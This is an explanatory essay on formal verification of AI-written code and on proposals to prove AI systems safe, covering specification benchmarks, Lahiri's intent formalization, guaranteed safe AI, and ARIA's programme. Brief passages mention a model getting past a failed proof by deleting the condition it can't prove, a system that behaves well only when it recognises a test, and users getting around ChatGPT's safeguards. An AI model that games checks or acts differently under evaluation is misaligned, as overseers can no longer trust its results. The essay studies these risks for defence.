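No one has reported a fault in lean-zip's specifications, but this may be because no one has looked for one with a suitable method. A fuzzer that checks for crashes can't detect that a theorem is too weak. Fonseca and colleagues found their specification bugs by asking what the systems' developers had meant to guarantee. For lean-zip, someone would have to compare the simple decoder with the DEFLATE standard and then check which theorems cover files from other programs.

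The pattern also makes testing easier. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A tester who knows which functions have proofs can spend most of their time on the rest. In lean-zip, the tester would have started with the archive parser.

None of these studies shows that verified programs have fewer bugs overall than unverified programs of similar quality. The Csmith study comes closest, because it tested every compiler the same way. Fonseca's team compared types of bugs rather than bug rates, and Gopinathan tested one library. The evidence does support the narrower claim that proofs largely eliminate the kind of error they address.

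AI changes verification mainly by reducing the work it takes. According to ImperialViolet, seL4's developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. When proofs take that much work, a team has to leave some code unverified. If agents can prove a compression library correct in two months, they could probably prove a size check in its archive parser quickly, once somebody asks for it. The runtime would take more work, because it is written in C++ and Lean's proofs don't cover it.

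## Program specifications written by language models

Before an agent can prove that an archive parser checks sizes, someone must state formally what the check must do. Language models now often write that formal statement too. A user describes a program in ordinary words, and a model returns the program, a specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The verifier checks the proof without using the user's description.

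### Too loose and too strict

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the first position of a number *x* in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if *x* isn't there. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use this task to explain how specifications go wrong. Here is a version of one of their faulty specifications for Verus, which verifies programs in the language Rust:

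```
spec fn pre_spec(list: Seq<i64>, x: i64) -> bool {
    forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i <= j < list.len() ==> list[i] <= list[j]
}

spec fn post_spec(list: Seq<i64>, x: i64, pos: int) -> bool {
    if pos == -1 {
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < list.len() ==> list[i] != x
    } else {
        0 <= pos < list.len() && list[pos] == x
    }
}
```

The first function is the precondition, which describes the valid inputs, in this case sorted lists. The second is the postcondition, which describes the right outputs for a valid input. If the answer is −1, *x* must not be in the list. Otherwise, *x* must be at the position returned, but the postcondition omits the original requirement that this be the first occurrence of *x*.

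Now suppose the model writes an ordinary binary search. It looks at the middle element, stops if that element is *x*, and otherwise discards the half that can't contain *x*. Given the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and *x* = 20, it finds 20 in the middle and returns 2. The right answer is 1. Once the model has supplied the usual proof hints, Verus will report success, because every answer the program gives satisfies the postcondition. One more condition on `pos`, added after `list[pos] == x`, would have made the proof impossible:

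```
&& forall|i: int| 0 <= i < pos ==> list[i] != x
```

A specification can fail by accepting wrong behaviour, as this one does, or by rejecting correct behaviour. Loosening a postcondition lets more programs pass, but loosening a precondition lets fewer pass, because the program then has to work on more inputs.

| Mistake | In the example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too loose | It omits "first" | A wrong program can pass |
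| Postcondition too strict | It never allows −1 | Every correct program fails |
| Precondition too strict | It excludes lists with repeated numbers | A wrong program can pass |
| Precondition too loose | It allows unsorted lists | A correct binary search fails |

In the third row, the postcondition may be perfect, but ordinary binary search still passes because it returns wrong results only on lists that the precondition excludes.

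As with misformalized theorems, mistakes that make proofs fail are usually less dangerous than those that don't. Researchers describe these mistakes in terms of "soundness" and "completeness", but *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the two words in the opposite way from Agarwal and colleagues. Calling a specification "too loose" or "too strict" is less ambiguous.

### Verus-SpecGym

The benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues published in May 2026 has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. For each task, an AI agent gets the problem in English, the data types, documentation for Verus and three examples of correct behaviour. The agent has to write only the precondition and the postcondition, and it can run Verus any number of times within limits of 75 minutes and $2.50.

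The hidden tests include correct inputs and outputs from Codeforces' judging. The incorrect ones come mainly from "hacks", inputs that competitors submit to break each other's programs. If Codeforces rejected a hack as an invalid input, the precondition should reject it too. If the input was valid and the attacked program gave a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. On average, a task has 158 tests of correct behaviour and 76 of incorrect behaviour, and the agent succeeds only if its specification classifies them all correctly.

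A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally run. The evaluator first has Verus try to prove that the formula accepts or rejects the test. If Verus can't prove either, the evaluator translates the formula into an ordinary Rust function and runs it. For example, a "for all" over the positions in a list becomes a loop. The team extended an existing Verus feature, `exec_spec`, to translate more kinds of formula. They also dropped its proof that the translation is faithful, because such proofs often fail even when the translation is good enough for testing. A fault in the translator could therefore produce a wrong verdict.

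| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all tests of correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that handled every correct case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Testing only the correct cases would have missed these errors. The last three models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect their ability to write Verus.

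One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. Another asks for the four sticks that make the best rectangle by a certain formula, and the same model's specification required a rectangle but not the best one. A third asks for a point that lies in all but at most one of several rectangles, and guarantees that such a point exists. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left out the guarantee, so nobody could prove any program correct against their specifications, because the point might not exist.

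GPT-5.3-Codex could often write a correct program for a task it had specified incorrectly. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it for Python programs for 187 such tasks, it solved 153. Its specifications also varied between attempts. In three runs over the whole benchmark, it specified 76 per cent of the tasks correctly at least once but only 35 per cent all three times. The 76 per cent figure is of limited use outside a benchmark, where the user has no hidden tests to show which attempt was correct.

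### Newer models and other benchmarks

The models in that table date from the first half of 2026 and worked on a small budget, so higher scores are possible. In November, *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models writing specifications in Lean. It tested them on its own set of 300 problems from the practice site LeetCode and on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 tasks with reference specifications written by people. VERINA's evaluator compares a model's specification with the reference on test cases. The table gives the newer models' success rates on a single attempt.

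| Model | AuXSpec's own 300 problems | VERINA | VERINA with test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| AuXSpec's 27-billion-parameter model | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled when the prompt included test cases, so its 42.1 per cent can't measure what the model is able to do. Scores in the first column are lower partly because a specification must also include a second version that Lean can execute, and AI judges reject specifications that merely restate an algorithm.

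Wang and colleagues trained the model in the last row from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 4.5 per cent on the 300 problems before training. Part of the training rewarded specifications that passed tests and satisfied AI judges. To check the judges, two of the researchers read 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and found 90 correct. All the errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid.

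CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, has 161 tasks and a stricter test, which requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both VERINA and CLEVER in October, using four set-ups. Between 85 and 96 per cent of the VERINA attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed, but the tests of behaviour were much less informative. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed and 469 didn't, and the evaluation software had reported an error in 357 of those 469. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore be due more to problems with the evaluator than to the model's mistakes.

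Nair and colleagues also tested a deliberately flawed specification for the task of returning any integer greater than *x*. They combined a perfect postcondition with a precondition that no input satisfies, so every program meets the specification, a flaw like the one in the contradictory CombiBench problem. The specification got full marks for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, because those tests ignored the precondition. It scored zero only on a separate test of whether the precondition accepts the inputs that the user needs.

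*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, July 2026) reports much lower figures. In this study, models received correct programs and had to insert assertions, which are conditions that should hold at particular points while the program runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.63 for correctness, which measures how often its assertions held when the correct program ran, and 0.26 for completeness, the share of deliberately broken programs they caught. An assertion that a list's length is at least zero would get a perfect correctness score but a completeness score of zero, because it is always true.

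This task differs from writing a specification from a description, and the model used was old. After Le-Anh and colleagues fine-tuned it on assertions that had passed both tests, it scored 0.81 and 0.68.

### How people check a specification

The easiest check is to try examples. In the first-position task, the list 10, 20, 30 would not expose the missing requirement, because each number occurs once. A tester needs a list with repeats and a wrong answer such as 2. But someone who thinks of that test has probably already thought of the requirement. The Codeforces hacks are especially useful because they come from people who were trying to break somebody else's work.

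Software can also generate the wrong answers used to test a specification. Lahiri describes a method that takes a correct example, alters the output, and measures how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. The result depends heavily on the alterations. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the loose specification accepts only two wrong answers, 2 and 3. If a tester tried every wrong answer from −1 to 100, the specification would reject 99 out of 101 and look excellent, so Lahiri wants alterations that resemble natural mistakes. Le-Anh and colleagues altered the programs instead, adding one-line bugs of the sort programmers make, and kept only the altered programs that passed some tests and failed others. Even then, a specification that catches every bug in the collection can miss a bug outside it.

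A third method compares the specification with a second specification of the same problem. Wang and colleagues gave each of their 3,037 LeetCode problems two postconditions, one written to state the requirement clearly and one that Lean could run, and tried to prove that they agreed. Lean could derive the runnable version from the clear one for about a third of the problems. The proof attempts exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed all the tests and the AI judges.

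Two specifications can agree because they contain the same mistake, which a proof of equivalence cannot detect. One of the researchers read the 300 problems in the test set and found 9 where both specifications contained the same misunderstanding.

Comparing a specification with a reference written by people has a similar weakness, because the reference can be wrong. One CLEVER task asks for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h*. The reference was presumably meant to say that the area is 0 if *a* is 0, and that otherwise twice the area divided by *a* is *h*. Nair and colleagues read it as having a misplaced bracket that puts both requirements under the condition that *a* is 0. On that reading, the reference requires nothing for any other base, so a program could return 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required 3, so it would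 fail a test of equivalence with the reference.

Another way to check a specification is to prove a property that should follow from it. The first position of *x* is unique, so if `post_spec` accepts both *p* and *q* for the same list, *p* should equal *q*. The proof fails for the loose specification, which accepts 1, 2 and 3, and succeeds once the missing condition is restored. This check would not catch a specification that asked for the last position, since that is also unique.

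Another way to check a specification is to prove that a trusted program meets it. Wang and colleagues proved this for all 300 test problems and found one error that the expert had missed. This kind of proof is good at exposing specifications that are too strict, but it can miss ones that are too loose, because a looser specification is easier to meet.

A model can judge a specification quickly, but it misses many errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed Agarwal and colleagues' tests, it declared 49 of them correct.

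### Lahiri's proposal

All these methods depend on knowing what the user wanted, and the request may not make that clear. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants to remove every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both would describe the task in the same words, so a model can't find the right answer by translating the request more carefully.

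In March 2026 Lahiri proposed making "intent formalization" a research priority. By this he means turning informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. He distinguishes it from autoformalization, which in his usage starts from a complete text. The specifications range from individual tests, to assertions checked as the program runs, to full specifications in languages such as Dafny and Verus, to specifications in special-purpose languages, from which software generates the program. A team would choose how far along this range to go based on how much reliability it needs.

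Asking the user is the most direct way to address the duplicates problem. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to build, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. It then shows the user a test, such as "for this list, the answer should be 1", and the user says whether it is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 per cent to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

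TiCoder bases its questions on disagreements between candidate programs. If every candidate stops at any matching element, they may all return 2, and the user never learns that the requirement "first" is missing. Sampling enough programs to find disagreements takes a lot of computation when the programs are long. The user can also answer a question incorrectly.

There is some evidence for the other levels too. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. At the far end, a system called 3DGen turned the English standards for 20 network formats into specifications in a special-purpose language, from which another tool generated provably correct parsers. Most of this evidence comes from Lahiri and his collaborators, and he acknowledges that the field has barely started on ordinary software, where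 programs run concurrently and change shared data, and most of the work is editing existing code. For an edit such as "add caching", it isn't obvious what the postcondition should be.

### When one model writes both

If a model writes the specification and the program separately and makes a slip in only one of them, the proof will often fail, which draws attention to the slip. A proof is unlikely to reveal a misreading of the request, because the same misreading is likely to appear in both. A model that misreads "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy of each number will write a program that does so and a specification that requires it.

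Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured how often programs verify against specifications that don't fully cover the request. They gave four models 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification and then a program to meet it. About 71 per cent of the programs verified, but only 44 per cent both verified and had a specification that covered every requirement on a human-written list. By this measure, nearly two in five verified programs had an inadequate specification. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the scoring software gives no credit for conditions it can't interpret.

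Better proof-writing hardly improves the specifications. When Qian and colleagues let DeepSeek V3.2 use the verifier's error messages to repair its C programs, the number that verified rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the requirements rose only from 8 to 11. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four models, verified programs for 391 of the 400 problems when people supplied the specification and it used the team's full method. When it had to write its own specifications, it fully succeeded on 262. Specification errors don't explain the whole gap, because a good specification also gives the model information about the task. But for problems of this size, writing the programs and proofs was no longer the main difficulty.

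There are practical reasons to let one model write both the program and its specification. Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, show a correct C function for the first-position task that the verifier Frama-C couldn't prove correct in the time allowed. The function moved through the array with a pointer, so nothing in the code recorded which part it had searched. Frama-C did verify a version with an index and a named result, because the specification and the proof hints could refer to those variables. Wang and Sun's system, VeriGen-C, writes and repairs the program and the specification together. On one set of contest problems, its success rate was 58.7 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for a single attempt without repair. The repairs probably account for some of that improvement.

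A model that can change both the program and its specification can get past a failed proof by deleting the condition it can't prove. Wang and Sun therefore check afterwards that the specification still has substantial content from the request. Qian and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, lock the specification before the model starts on the program. This seems safer, at least where nobody will read the result, though it doesn't help if the specification omitted a condition from the start.

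Using a different model for the specification could catch some misreadings. In Verus-SpecGym, 486 tasks were solved by at least one of the top three models but only 214 by all three, so the models often failed on different tasks. A disagreement between two models' specifications would therefore be a good reason to consult the user.

### Is a specification easier to read than a program?

The usual argument for verified AI code is that people can read a short specification instead of a long program. For the first-position task, this argument is fairly strong if the program is a binary search, because programmers often get the boundaries slightly wrong, while the specification is the same whatever method the program uses. The argument is weak if the program scans the list from the left and stops at the first match. That program is easier to read than its specification, and its code makes it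 obvious that the result is the first match.

Someone reviewing a specification also has to notice what is missing. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it didn't require every common element to be in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check that altered the outputs found the gap, which arose because the specification used a one-way implication instead of "if and only if".

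An even shorter specification seems to have misled people who were looking for exactly this kind of problem. Nair and colleagues print CLEVER's reference specification for adding two integers and treat it as agreeing with the obvious requirement. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
∃ result, impl x y = result → result - x - y = 0
```

This line is supposed to spare people from reading the program `x + y`. In it, `impl x y` is the program's output. The line requires only that there be some number `result` such that, if the program returns `result`, then `result` equals *x* + *y*. For any program, one can choose a number that the program doesn't return. The "if" part is then false, which makes the whole statement true, so even a program that always returns 0 meets the specification. Replacing the arrow with "and" would fix the specification.

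None of these studies gave some people the specification and others the program to see who found more mistakes, so it is hard to say how often reading the specification is better. It is probably better when a program's purpose is much simpler than its method, as with sorting, or with a compression library where decompressing the compressed data must return the original. For short functions full of special cases, the specification may be as long as the code and less familiar to the reader.

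The TiCoder results suggest that people do better with concrete cases, and an executable specification can supply them. For a small input, a tool could run the postcondition on every possible answer and list the ones it accepts. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and *x* = 20, the loose specification would accept 1, 2 and 3, and the user could see that something was wrong without knowing any logic.

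## Proposals to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

A specification for searching a sorted list concerns only the program's input and output. With a self-driving car, people also care about what happens after the program produces its output, when the brakes slow the wheels and the tyres grip the road. Proving anything about that requires a mathematical description of the road.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving that AI systems in general are safe in the physical world, including systems more intelligent than people. They think testing alone can't give enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges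 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, uses a world model in addition to the specification and the verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the possible results and their probabilities. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, it can return a set of candidates, and a cautious verifier checks all of them. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.

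Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and *m* the world model. The specification is a function φ that gives each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1. For a car, φ(π, *m*) might be the probability of driving for an hour without a collision, and a regulator might require at least 0.999999. The verifier calculates φ(π, *m*) or a range that contains it. As with Necula's untrusted programs, it doesn't matter how the AI system was made, as long as the system or its output passes the check.

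Here, "guaranteed" can mean a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate only as the computer keeps running. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Numbers in different columns of the table aren't comparable.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
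|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
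| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
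| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, trying the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 5 in the world-model column suits theorems like lean-zip's round trip, which concerns only what the functions return. It doesn't suit claims about collisions, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds.

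Many world models also have to include people. A model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a human-level AI system, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. Such a proof is sometimes impossible. If a pedestrian might step out five metres in front of a fast car at any moment, no controller can be guaranteed to avoid a collision. Someone then has to exclude some behaviour from the model or weaken the specification, and either choice is a judgement about acceptable risk.

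### A proof that a car stops within 50 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, when an obstacle appears. The control system takes half a second to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the calculation is:

```
stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)
                  = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6)
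                  ≈ 43 m
```

A proof that the car stops within 50 metres therefore holds. In Lean, one could state a more general theorem that covers lower speeds, faster reactions and somewhat weaker brakes:

```
theorem stops_in_time (v t a : ℝ) (hv₀ : 0 ≤ v) (hv : v ≤ 20)
    (ht : t ≤ 0.5) (ha : 5 ≤ a) :
    v * t + v^2 / (2 * a) ≤ 50
```

The theorem is true because the first term is at most 10 and the second at most 40.

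If it rains and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 metres to stop and is still moving at almost 13 m/s (46 km/h) after 50 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption `ha` is false, and running more proof checkers would never reveal that.

The theorem states `ha` explicitly, but the formula also assumes a level road and constant braking, and neither appears as a hypothesis. An engineer reviewing this proof would need to question the formula as well as the listed conditions.

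The engineer could instead assume the worst. The table shows what that costs, with 1 m/s² as a rough figure for ice.

| Braking assumed | Stopping distance from 72 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 43 m | 78 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 72 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 77 m | 57 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 210 m | 34 km/h |

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be conservative where feasible, but a model conservative enough to cover every condition may result in a system that nobody wants to use. For example, a car that must be safe on ice but has no information about the weather could never exceed 34 km/h, even in summer.

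### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say that proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible.

They want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with safety rules. Other machines would check for permission or proof before each dangerous action, under rules they call provable contracts. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The design software, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage.

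Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs that pass these checks to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and other software would turn them into ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool analyzed it and wrote a Python program that did the same, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, so the guarantee applies only if people run the Python program instead.

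In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. They were right to expect rapid progress on both, as lean-zip shows. They left writing the specification to people, assisted by AI, and that has not become easy.

One of their easier targets is a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials, which they think is quite easy to specify. A proof of that property would not keep out a thief with a stolen password, because the stolen password is a valid credential. Elsewhere they report that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. Proving that the lock opened only for the right code would not have stopped anyone who guessed it.

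Their claim that an AI system can't prove a falsehood also depends on the checker being correct. The false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted in 2026 show that AI can help people find errors in a checker, though developers can fix them.

The claim that proof is the only path is harder to defend. Tegmark and Omohundro think that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. But a system can be safe without anyone having a proof, and other defences can limit the damage if it is unsafe. If "guarantee" means proof, then by definition only proof provides one, and we learn little from that about whether other methods are good enough.

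### What ARIA has funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, has funded work on a version of these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

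The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid progress in general AI models, which made building better verification tools more useful than investing in specialised AI systems to use them. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and Nora Ammann is now the director.

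In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that the agency cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

The tools include a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Another is a database, designed for AI agents, that can reject new theorems submitted without a proof. People would use interfaces that help them write specifications and notice hidden assumptions. Ammann expects these specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to trust.

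For systems too complicated for ordinary proofs, the programme is pursuing certificates that AI can find and a simple checker can verify. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, such as the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the number always falls until the pendulum hangs at rest, the pendulum must settle there, and nobody has to simulate every possible swing. When people can't write such a function by hand, researchers can train a neural network to find one. The checker still relies on equations for the system, so a certificate for a power grid would apply to the real grid only as far as the equations describe it accurately.

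The programme's tooling budget is fully committed, and ARIA mentions a team working with industrial partners on AI that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. But Ammann's plan mostly describes aims, and she doesn't name a finished system from the programme that has a safety guarantee. Her evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier programme at the American military research agency DARPA. Its teams put verified software, including seL4, on real vehicles and had skilled attackers try to break in. The verified parts withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter that carried people.

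### Fetzer's objection

Long before these proposals, the philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that even ordinary program verification could never be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. He distinguished between an algorithm, which is a logical structure, and a program that causes things to happen in a machine. People can prove theorems about the algorithm, but what the machine does also depends on physics.

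Computer scientists reacted angrily. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published the article, accuses Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's goals, because verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. On this view, a proof removes one source of error, and engineers deal with faulty chips in other ways.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter reply. If the specification for a real program on a real computer is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a real program, but only because the specification requires nothing. If the specification requires the computer to do something, the proof needs assumptions about the hardware.

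Fetzer was right about the distinction, and `stops_in_time` illustrates it, since the theorem is about three real numbers and would be true even if cars didn't exist. Whether this is a serious objection depends on what defenders of verification promise. The seL4 developers publish their assumptions about the processor, so they already admit his point. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise present a guarantee as relative to a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro go further, writing that it would be "provably physically impossible" for hardware to break its contract. Nobody can prove that about a particular chip, because someone has to examine the chip to find out whether it matches its design.

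Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already exploited this gap, hacking formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the hardware. They support Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extend proofs to sensors, memory and processors, and to use hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would make attacks harder, but the proofs would still depend on assumptions about materials, manufacturing and what counts as tampering.

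Ammann identifies a related open problem, which is how to give someone who receives a proof good reason to believe it is about the system they are using. For example, a customer who uses an AI model over the internet can check a certificate without knowing whether the company is running the certified model.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A guarantee can account for errors in the world model by including their probability. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

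This bound weakens quickly. Suppose a car's computer makes ten decisions a second, and the chance that its model is wrong, ε, is one in a million per decision. An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96.5 per cent. After 100 hours it is less than 3 per cent. The car would probably do much better, since most errors in a model don't cause a crash, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. A guarantee of 99.99 per cent over 100 hours would require an ε of about one in 36 billion.

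Someone has to estimate ε from driving data, because the proof doesn't supply it. This brings back the difficulty with testing that the proposal was supposed to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing help from its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only in similar conditions. If other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars, the estimate could become wrong.

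Combining separate safeguards can give a much lower failure rate. If a self-driving car's camera and laser sensor each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they both miss only one in a million. But heavy rain can affect both sensors at once, and multiplying their failure rates then makes the car look safer than it is.

Another answer is to check the assumptions while the system runs. In the vehicle that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, monitors compare the conditions on the road with those in the world model. If they no longer match, a backup controller takes over, because switching off the main controller in a moving car would be dangerous. The backup has fewer safety rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about the world.

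In the braking example, a monitor could estimate the road's grip and have the car slow to 57 km/h whenever available braking fell to 3 m/s². But if the car discovers the water only after driving onto it at 72 km/h, it can't stop within 50 metres until it has slowed to 57 km/h, which takes about two seconds and 37 metres of gentle braking at 2 m/s². To keep the 50-metre guarantee at all times, the car would have to detect the wet surface in advance or slow down whenever rain was possible.

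A monitor also checks only what its designers thought to measure. A grip sensor won't detect that a mechanic has fitted the wrong brake pads until the car brakes. Monitoring is still probably the most practical of these defences, because it can reveal a false assumption before anyone gets hurt.

### DNA is harder to model than a car

The formula for a braking car has three variables, and engineers know roughly when it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose AI systems that would verify that any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Their world model for this task is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology."

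In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that biologists don't know what all human DNA does. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't solve the problem, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Someone would have to measure those facts, which vary from person to person.

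Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that people can write down enough of them to prove anything useful about a new virus.

They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not seem to follow. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful outcome in advance. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

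A stronger reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early targets. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, or refuse any order without a digital signature from an approved biosafety committee. A proof about its software wouldn't require a model of the human body. The proof wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that the list omitted or the committee wrongly approved, but it would turn a question about biology into one about software, which people are much better at verifying.

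The same approach works for cars. People can specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a certain distance from any person, even though they can't fully specify the software that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. When the specification covers the whole car, the world model must include how often the recognition software makes mistakes.

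### Can anyone define harm?

For a general-purpose assistant, there may be no narrow property that covers what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful avoids having to predict the future, but it calls for a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

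They offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each possible outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default score for what would normally be expected. An action harms someone if its outcome scores below the default and another available action would have led to a better outcome.

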